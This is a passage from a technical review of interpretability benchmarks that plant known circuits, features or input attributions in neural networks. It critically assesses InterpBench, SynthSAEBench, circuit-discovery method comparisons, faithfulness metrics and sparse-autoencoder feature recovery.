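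If the loss reaches zero, the graph correctly predicts the result of every swap that the training covers. But training never swaps the parts of the network that the planter left unassigned, so those parts can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the assigned node computes 3x + 2, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds up all three. The output is always right. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping the assigned node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also right. But swapping the node that computes x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 when the output should have stayed at 5, so this node affects the output even though the answer key leaves it out.

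Their strict version (SIIT) adds a loss on the unassigned nodes,

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

where U is an unassigned node and y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping U should now change nothing. A further loss, on the network's ordinary output, keeps it accurate when nobody intervenes.

The strict loss still leaves some gaps. An unassigned node can contribute a constant. If it always adds 2, swapping it replaces 2 with 2, and the loss stays at zero. The loss also constrains the model only on inputs like those used in training. The loss's first version swapped one unassigned node at a time, so a second could act as a backup for the first. Gupta and colleagues later changed this by including each unassigned node in the swap with a probability of one half. They also assigned whole attention heads and MLPs, so the training controls which heads matter but not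 how a head computes its output or which connections carry that output.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. The circuits for 85 of them came from Tracr models. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the programs for those Tracr models, and the other 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining transformer does indirect object identification, using a simplified form of the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2.

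The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled Tracr models usually have one or two, so some heads can stay outside the circuit. Each Tracr head is assigned to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer. Each task used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs as training data, and training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

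Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the Tracr-based models and the name-completion model in detail. They trained these 16 until every validation swap gave the right result, for both assigned and unassigned nodes. The 69 models they added later come very close to this standard but don't always meet it. For example, in a model that counts how often each token (piece of text) occurs, 99.6 per cent of swaps on unassigned nodes left the output unchanged.

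To validate the circuits, they swapped one node at a time and counted how often the output changed. In 14 of the 16 models, no unassigned node changed the output more than 1 per cent of the time, and the highest figures in the other two were 4 and 9 per cent. Most circuit nodes nearly always changed the output. Models trained without the strict loss failed this check because many of their unassigned nodes had large effects. The published name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small also does poorly on this check. Its nodes changed the output 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes had more effect than some inside. The first MLP, which the published circuit doesn't cover, changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time.

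Some results in the validation tables cast doubt on using the models as an answer key. For example, in the model that copies its input, at least one circuit node has no measurable effect when swapped, so a method that correctly ignores this node gets a lower recall score.

Setting nodes to zero instead of swapping them also gives different results. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the typical unassigned node changed 75 per cent of outputs. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, and that the result may mean the circuits are not entirely true. The strict loss permits constant contributions, which would produce this result.

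Accuracy also fell when they replaced all the unassigned nodes at once with their average activations. It stayed at 100 per cent in two models but dropped to zero in the one that computes the fraction of "x". They had counted an output as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1, accuracy was 84 per cent. The planted circuit in that model therefore fails a test that is close to the usual measure of faithfulness.

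### How realistic the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with "natural" ones, transformers of the same size that they trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. In one comparison, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between weight distributions for the "x" model. This divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.16 between the strict and natural models and 6.87 between the Tracr and natural models.

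In the other comparison, the researchers ran ACDC, a circuit discovery method, at many thresholds on each kind of model, disabled the nodes it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the natural models' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the strict models and 0.57 with those of the Tracr models. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in Tracr models than in strict ones.

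So the strict models are clearly more realistic than compiled ones, but both checks are fairly weak. Models trained with plain IIT scored slightly better on each (0.12 and 0.86), even though they don't contain the right circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a claim, but the scores still show that a model can look natural by these measures whether or not the planting worked. The natural models are also tiny networks that each do one task, so a model that resembles them may not resemble a language model.

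Manual inspection showed that the strict models had very small gradients, which may be unnatural. Gradients measure how much the output responds to a small change in an activation, and several discovery methods depend on them. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training to 100 per cent made the gradients so small.

### Five discovery methods on the same circuits

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give compact definitions of three of the five methods that Gupta and colleagues compared. ACDC goes through the edges and removes each one whose removal leaves performance within a set tolerance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It runs the model on a normal input and an altered one, and gives the edge from u to v the score

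(x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x′_u are the activations of u on the two inputs and L is the measure of task performance. The formula treats the network as if it were linear near the normal input. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves on this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The remaining two methods are forms of subnetwork probing (SP), which learns a mask that keeps as few parts as possible. Node SP masks components and edge SP masks connections.

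Gupta and colleagues ran all five methods on the 16 main models and computed the AUROC over edges for each. The table lists every pair of methods, with the better-performing one first. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Pair | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
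| ACDC, edge SP | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| ACDC, node SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC, EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG, edge SP | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, node SP | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| EAP-IG, EAP | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| Edge SP, node SP | 0.65 | 0.016 |
| Edge SP, EAP | 0.89 | 0.00003 |
| Node SP, EAP | 0.84 | 0.0002 |

They conclude that ACDC is significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, but its lead over edge SP is doubtful. With ten comparisons, a cautious significance threshold would be 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the p-value for that lead is 0.028. It seems safer to say that ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP are hard to tell apart, that node SP is behind ACDC and EAP-IG, and that EAP is last. This order doesn't hold for every model. On a task that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, ACDC did worse than every method except EAP.

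(The paper attributes the p-values to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the fact that all the methods ran on the same models. With 16 scores per method, that test could not give 0.028 for an effect size of 0.54. The numbers fit a paired test, which would be the better choice anyway.)

ACDC still clearly beat node SP in this comparison, whereas an earlier evaluation that relied largely on hand-analysed circuits could not separate ACDC from SP. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Node SP doesn't choose edges, so an edge counted as selected whenever node SP kept both of its ends, which tends to add false positives.

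Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. This doesn't follow for EAP if the small gradients are a by-product of the planting. EAP's score is a difference multiplied by a gradient, so it could have failed because of how these models were trained. Success on the benchmark may not carry over to large models either, because the tasks are, according to Mueller and colleagues, relatively simple as a result of people designing the circuits by hand.

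### Later work with the same models

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) use planted circuits both to train and to test a discovery method. The method is a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input. It learns from 25 models with known circuits and then predicts the circuits of 16 others. They evaluated 46 versions and selected one by cross-validation on the 25 training models. It reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models. When they cut the connections that let it combine information from different edges, the median fell only to 0.926. Another method they adapted, which fits each model separately and uses no answer key, reached 0.950. So there is little sign yet that learning from other models' answer keys helps. If it did help, the method might still have learned patterns specific to the planting procedure rather than something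 about circuits.

They also needed more models than InterpBench had, so they applied the strict training to 30 more TracrBench programs. Only 8 of the resulting models passed their check and went into the benchmark. Planting by training evidently fails quite often, and dropping the failures biases the benchmark towards circuits that are easy to plant.

Another difficulty is that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* had to convert InterpBench circuits from the sets of nodes that the benchmark runs into sets of edges. Keeping only the published edges could leave out contributions that the nodes make. To reproduce the behaviour exactly, the paper kept every outgoing edge of every circuit node, which for one task turned 30 edges into 587. Most of the 587 may be unimportant, but the training never tested edges individually. The list of nodes is therefore more reliable than the list of edges, although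 the comparison of the five methods used edges.

### Writing information into chosen weights

All of these models are small, and each does one task. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) start instead from a full language model. In their INJ benchmark, they write a new piece of information into a small subset of the model's weights, and a localisation method has to find those weights. Their published code does this in four models, using text from the ECBD dataset. The largest model is a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights.

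The methods that Chang and colleagues tested include zeroing out neurons and integrated gradients, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). They also tested two methods they had adapted from pruning, the practice of removing parts that a network can do without. Precision and recall apply directly to the weights or neurons that a method returns, and the chance level is easy to calculate. If the information went into 0.1 per cent of the neurons, a random selection of the same size would have a recall of about 0.1 per cent.

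This design tests methods on a realistic network, with its superposition and redundancy. The answer key is also certain in one respect, because anything the model learned from the injection must be in the weights that changed. But the key records where the researchers wrote the information, which may differ from where the model depends on it. Some of the changed weights may contribute almost nothing, and the model also needs many unchanged weights to turn the stored information into words. A method that returned the most important unchanged weights would get no credit. Models may also store text less compactly when they memorise it during ordinary training. Because the original models are public, anyone could find the answer by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, so the test is blind only if the method has no access to the original.

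Chang and colleagues pair INJ with a second benchmark, DEL, which uses text that a model memorised during its original training. DEL has no answer key, so they disable the neurons that a method returns and check whether the model can still reproduce the text. According to the survey, it was hard with every method to erase the target text without damaging other memorised text. That could be a fault of the methods, or the model may use the same neurons for many texts.

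### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses known circuits to examine faithfulness itself. Ten of its 14 tasks use planted reference circuits from InterpBench. The other four use unplanted reference circuits from published analyses of pretrained models.

The first experiment leaves discovery methods out. It makes candidate circuits by removing some components of the reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it, so that every candidate for a task has the same size. The edits range from one component to 75 per cent of the circuit. Each candidate then gets two scores:

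- Faithfulness, measured on 100 prompts, is high when the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit is low.
- Held-out behaviour, measured on 100 other prompts, is usually the share of answers on which the circuit and the full model agree. (For one task it is the share of valid answers.)

Running a circuit alone requires replacing the signals from the rest of the network. The held-out test always replaces them with activations from other prompts, which the paper calls resampling. For faithfulness, the paper tries resampling, average activations and zeros. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if the circuit with the worse held-out behaviour gets the higher faithfulness score.

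With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of candidate pairs on the planted tasks, and between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent on the others. Most of these errors lost little held-out behaviour, and those that lost at least five percentage points made up fewer than 1 in 100 of all pairs. Comparisons between a candidate and the planted circuit itself were more reliable, with an error rate of at most 9.3 per cent on any task and an average loss per error that was always below 0.35 points.

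Zeroing activations gives much worse results. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements of a sequence, faithfulness misranked 71.7 per cent of the comparisons with the planted circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. The planting probably contributes to this. Strict training lets unassigned nodes supply constants, and zeroing removes those constants, so even the true circuit may stop working. The figure is therefore better evidence against zeroing activations in InterpBench models than against faithfulness in general. That explanation doesn't apply to the pretrained models, but on one of their tasks, completing a later year, zeroing still misranked 53.4 per cent of candidate pairs.

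The second experiment uses circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP, again of equal size. The table shows the share of misranked pairs within each method's output.

| Replacement signals | Planted circuits (10 tasks) | Pretrained models (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

With resampling, individual methods on the pretrained models had misranking rates from 13.2 per cent for edge SP to 24.4 per cent for EAP-IG. The average loss per error was between about 1 and 2 points, so many of these errors were between circuits of similar quality, where mistakes are likely but make little difference. Using a different output measure didn't help, as two alternatives to KL divergence misranked 16.4 and 17.6 per cent of the pairs.

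*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* argues that the replacement signals cause the errors, because they give the circuit inputs that it would not normally get. The paper tested this by restoring some of the original signals around the circuits in 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and some attempts restored 80 per cent of the groups of surrounding connections, which brings both circuits much closer to the full model. Restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough for 60 pairs, which is stronger evidence.

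The paper judges circuits by their behaviour and not by their overlap with the planted circuit, even on tasks where the planted circuit is known. It acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. This probably happened on a task that reverses a sequence, where the planted circuit agreed with the full model on 97.8 per cent of answers and the circuits from all four discovery methods did better on average. A benchmark that ranked these circuits by behaviour would place the planted one last. The ten planted tasks could be used to test behavioural scoring more directly, by checking whether faithfulness rises with the number of planted components a candidate contains.

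## Planting known features in activations

Testing whether a method can find features requires only activations, not the working network needed to plant a circuit. Researchers can write these activations directly, as in the earlier example that turned "animal" and "plural" into four points in space. Serious tests use thousands of features and millions of activations, but the procedure is much the same.

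### The generator step by step

1. Draw N random directions φ₁, φ₂, … of length 1. They stay fixed from then on and form the core of the answer key.
2. For each example, decide which features fire. Feature i fires with probability pᵢ, in which case zᵢ is 1, and otherwise zᵢ is 0.
3. Draw a strength αᵢ for every feature that fires.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.

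In symbols,

αᵢ = zᵢ × max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

a = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + b

where a is the activation, μᵢ is the feature's typical strength, σᵢ is how much the strength varies, εᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution, and b is a constant offset. The planter also records every z and α in the answer key.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nearly every paper on a new SAE design already includes an experiment of this kind, but many use fewer than ten independent features and each has its own set-up, so nobody can compare the results. SynthSAEBench, their attempt at a larger, shared version, also makes the features depend on one another.

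### Correlation, hierarchy and mutual exclusion

SynthSAEBench uses a Gaussian copula to make features fire together. It draws one normally distributed number for each feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends only on pᵢ, so adding correlations doesn't change how often each feature fires. For example, a feature that fires on 10 per cent of examples has a threshold of 1.28. Two such features fire together on 1 per cent of examples if their numbers are independent, and on 3.2 per cent if the correlation is 0.5.

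In practice the correlations are much weaker. The paper's formula gives a typical correlation of about 0.05 in the standard configuration, so the two features above would occur together on about 1.2 per cent of examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlation setting from zero to two and a half times its standard value and saw only modest effects. But a numerical safeguard shrinks all the correlations when any feature's share becomes too large, which by the same formula keeps the typical correlation below about 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly correlated features.

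Hierarchy is a stronger form of dependence. In the standard configuration, 10,880 features form 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can fire only if its parent fires, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Siblings are mutually exclusive, like "dog" and "bird", so if several would fire at once, the generator keeps one at random. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

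These rules suppress some firings, so the generator raises the initial probabilities to compensate. Suppose four siblings should each fire on 2 per cent of examples, and their parent fires on 10 per cent. Each sibling then has to fire on 20 per cent of the examples where the parent does. If each started at 20 per cent, the siblings would suppress one another and each rate would fall to 14.8 per cent. The generator therefore multiplies the starting rate by 1 plus the combined rate of the other three siblings, which raises it to 32 per cent and leaves 19.7 per cent after suppression.

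### The standard configuration

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005, and about 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the planted directions are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They concede that nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how correlated or hierarchical those features are.

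The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to learn. Chanin assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Having too few latents makes the test harder, because a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by pointing between several features, so training favors latents that mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as the problem that a better SAE should solve. That is a fair choice, but a poor score at this width doesn't show that the same design would fail with enough latents.

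Later users have changed the configuration. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) sets the width to the full 16,384 in one experiment and turns off the link between a child's strength and its parent's. Its scores are not comparable with those from the standard version.

### How well different SAEs recover the features

An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is on an example, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. The designs in these tests differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

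- A standard SAE penalises the total activity of its latents.
- TopK keeps the k most active latents on each example.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of k per example across a batch, so some examples get more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activity below it to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activation from just the first few latents, which encourages those latents to learn common, general features.
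- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained all of these except plain TopK on 200 million activations, with an average of 15 to 45 active latents per example and five seeds for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 of firing, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between and were nearly identical to each other when about 20 or 25 latents were active.

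The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, well below the 0.974 of the supervised classifiers mentioned earlier. The comparison favors the classifiers because they learned from the answer key. Still, their score shows that the activations contain enough information to tell almost exactly when each of the common features fires, and that a simple linear readout can extract it, so the SAEs' errors must have another cause.

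Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption that features are directions. The benchmark supports only the first part of this conclusion. The SAEs fail even when the assumption holds, so a false assumption can't be the whole explanation for their failures on language models. But the generator builds the assumption in, so the benchmark can't test whether it holds in real networks, and both the SAEs and the assumption could be at fault.

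The benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, a suite of tests for such SAEs, even though they reconstruct poorly.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well and do badly on SAEBench.
- Latents are worse than supervised classifiers at detecting a concept.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
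- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This makes the benchmark more credible than a toy example with ten features. But its designers knew these patterns in advance, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

### How the wrong features can reconstruct well

The wrong directions in the animal-and-plural example reconstructed everything, but they needed more non-zero strengths than the planted pair. A cap on the number of active latents doesn't always rule out such answers. Suppose two planted features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has three latents with the directions

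(0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

Each latent's activity is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. On the activation (1, 0), the first two latents each have an activity of 0.71, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). On (0, 1), the contributions of the first and third latents add up to (0, 1) in the same way. The three latents reconstruct every activation that the two features can produce, with at most two latents active at once, but none has a cosine above 0.71 with either feature. If the SAE may use two latents per example, its reconstruction error is the same as that of a correct SAE.

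Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study a simplified loss that is computed on each feature separately, which is a good approximation when features are very sparse. This loss is zero exactly when the SAE correctly reconstructs every feature in isolation, which it can do without any latent lining up with a feature. When there are more latents than features, some solutions have zero loss but recover none of the features.

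Training doesn't have to end up at such a solution, though. Tang and colleagues planted 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if an encoder direction had a cosine above 0.95 with it. By this strict standard TopK recovered 84.9 per cent of the features, BatchTopK 84.8 per cent and Matryoshka 83.7 per cent, while standard and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. (Around ten features are active at once in this benchmark, more than the approximation allows for, so it isn't a direct test of the theory.)

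Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which made the planted directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, while the other designs explained less. But matching pursuit also became worse at recovering the planted features, as measured by MCC and F1.

Chance overlaps between activations and dictionary directions may explain this. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions captures about 0.9 per cent of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7 per cent in 768 and 5 per cent in 256. Matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary again after each subtraction, so it can collect many of these overlaps. An ordinary encoder is less able to exploit the overlaps because it chooses its latents in a single step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso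 think this may be why more elaborate encoders have struggled to beat simple ones on language models.

A related gap appears in language models, where the true features are unknown. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four SAE designs on activations from three models and found that a small amount of data was often enough to preserve reconstruction. Getting the same individual latents as an SAE trained on all the data could take much more. A latent that depends on the size of the training set is a poor candidate for a real feature, though a reproducible latent may also be wrong.

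### Three thousand features in a hundred dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler but more crowded test, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They set every SAE to the correct dictionary size and average number of active features (20). Nobody knows either number for a language model, so in this respect the test was easier than using SAEs on a real model.

In the first version, all features fired equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the features the other three designs missed were recoverable.

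In the second version, the most common features fired on about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest on 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common features.

These two numbers are compatible because explained variance measures how much of the activity an SAE captures, and most of the activity comes from a few features. With this range of rates, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest half of the dictionary with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

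The evidence does not support recommending TopK to everyone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic experiment with 128 features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when k rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. The table shows the share of variance explained and the average best cosine between planted and learned directions.

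| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Best cosine, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Best cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues take this as confirmation that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery, and they are right about the absolute numbers. Explaining 80 per cent of the variance sounds much better than an average best cosine of 0.32. But ranking these eight SAEs by reconstruction gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ranking by reconstruction was badly wrong in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which included matching pursuit, so how far reconstruction misleads evidently depends on which designs are compared.

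The two studies also disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which rank first in one and last in the other on the same benchmark. The studies use different measures, and Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width of their SAEs for this experiment. Training may also matter, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the Matryoshka training loss to revive latents that had stopped firing. Until someone reconciles the two results, it seems safer to treat each as a finding about a particular training recipe.

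### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Real activations come without a key, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the proxy scores instead. If these scores reflect what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat one with random parts. They built three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so training affects only when the latents fire.
- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
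- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the main comparison, the baselines explained 0.79 of the variance and the trained SAEs explained 0.85. On interpretability, which measures how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about something (such as the country a city is in) without changing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72. TopK had no special advantage here, so its success on the synthetic data may not carry over.

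Trained SAEs usually score better than the random baselines, but by small margins, so saying that the baselines "match" them is slightly too strong. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The headline figures also come from different baselines. For BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma, the 0.69 on probing came from a frozen decoder that scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 on editing came from a soft-frozen decoder that scored 0.66 on probing.

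The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, while the best match by chance in a dictionary of this size would be only about 0.1. These SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal about real features. A stricter baseline, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is more convincing. Its latents can reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, yet the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Good scores on these tests are weak evidence that individual latents point at real features, and anyone who reports them for a new SAE should also report the frozen baselines.

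### Finding a direction and finding a working latent

Most of these recovery figures come from comparing directions, but people use latents to detect features and to change a model's behaviour. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents with the right directions can do both. The test used a tiny network trained to compress 32 sparse variables into 8 dimensions, which kept 22 of the variables and dropped the rest. Bal read the directions of those 22 from the weights and used them as the answer key for TopK SAEs with 128 latents.

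A feature counted as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. For each match, Bal then presented the feature alone on 500 samples and recorded whether the latent fired. He also set the latent to zero to see whether the network's output for that feature fell, and forced it on to see whether the output rose. Ablation specificity is the fall in the intended output from zeroing the latent, divided by the average change in the other outputs.

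| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by direction | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, that up to 77 per cent of the features passing the 0.90 bar have a latent that never fires. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of all 22 matches were inactive, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the bar. In that configuration, the k = 13 SAEs recovered an average of 11 per cent of the features, about what 128 random directions would achieve in 8 dimensions. So the 77 per cent mostly describes latents that would not have counted as recoveries. The table's figures of 2 of 22 and 3 of 18 are better because they come from a repeat with stricter control of randomness. Even so, the exact numbers deserve little weight, because recovery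 jumped from 11 per cent to 18 of 22 features between the runs and Bal used a single seed for the repeat.

All five inactive matches have the same cause. The network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along a single line, and the SAE learned one latent for each line. In the k = 4 SAE, for example, one latent fired on every sample of feature 1 and never on feature 8, which points the opposite way. Its cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997, so a score that ignores the sign counts feature 8 as recovered almost perfectly. Better training wouldn't fix this, because it would only align the latent more closely with the line.

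Forcing this latent to a negative value raised the output for feature 8, and the effect was very specific. Bal concludes that a feature can be impossible to monitor but easy to steer through the same latent. That is true of the latent's direction, but the SAE's encoder can never give the latent a negative value.

Keeping the sign when matching directions would have rejected all five cases without any intervention. The audit is therefore strong evidence against using unsigned cosines to match SAE latents, and weaker evidence that correctly signed matches often fail to fire. Bal did see one correctly signed match fail, a latent with a cosine of 0.924 that was not among the k most active, but the failure occurred only in some builds of the software. He also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, where 7 of 83 concepts matched a latent at a lower threshold of 0.5 and one of the seven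 latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate, but checking whether a latent fires takes only one pass through the encoder, so there is little reason to leave it out.

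## Planting which inputs matter and checking that the model uses them

Researchers can also plant an answer in a network's inputs. Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. A negative score means that the part counted against that output. ("Feature" here means a part of the input, not a variable that the network represents internally.) The methods that appear most often in benchmarks work as follows:

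- Gradient scores an input by how much the output responds to a small change in it. Input × gradient multiplies this by the input's value.
- Integrated gradients (IG) moves in small steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the input. DeepLIFT also explains the difference from a baseline, but passes it back through the layers.
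- Occlusion replaces one part at a time with a baseline value and records the change in output. RISE does something similar with many random masks.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs.
- Shapley values add the inputs one at a time and average each input's effect over every possible order. KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Shapley value sampling are approximations.
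- GradCAM combines activations from inside an image network into a coarse map of the image.

In the usual test, the planter generates data in which only certain inputs determine the label, and trains a model until it predicts the label well. The scorer then checks whether the method gives those inputs the highest scores.

### When the model ignores part of the planted answer

The planted answer in this test describes the data, but the trained model may have found another way to get the label right. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a training set of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and the other has a round object in each place. The planted answer is both objects. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when only the edge objects were present. With only the central objects, its accuracy fell to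 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

An attribution method that correctly pointed to the edge object alone would miss half of this answer key. Two images are an extreme case. A larger, more varied data set would make the same shortcut less likely, but high accuracy can't rule it out. When an explanation scores badly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem.

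### Suppressor variables

A model can also depend on an input that the key leaves out. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very small example with two inputs,

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal to predict and d is noise. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so it depends equally on both inputs, although x₂ is pure noise. If s and d are independent and vary by the same amount, x₁ alone explains half the variance in s and x₂ alone explains none of it, but together they explain all of it.

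Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another input. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that the parts of a photograph's background that show the lighting could be suppressors. They may be unrelated to what the object is, but a model could use them to correct the object's colours.

An answer key taken from the data lists only x₁, while one taken from the model lists both inputs. A method that returns both inputs has a precision of 0.5 against the data key and a perfect score against the model key. A method that returns only x₁ has a perfect score against the data key and a recall of 0.5 against the model key.

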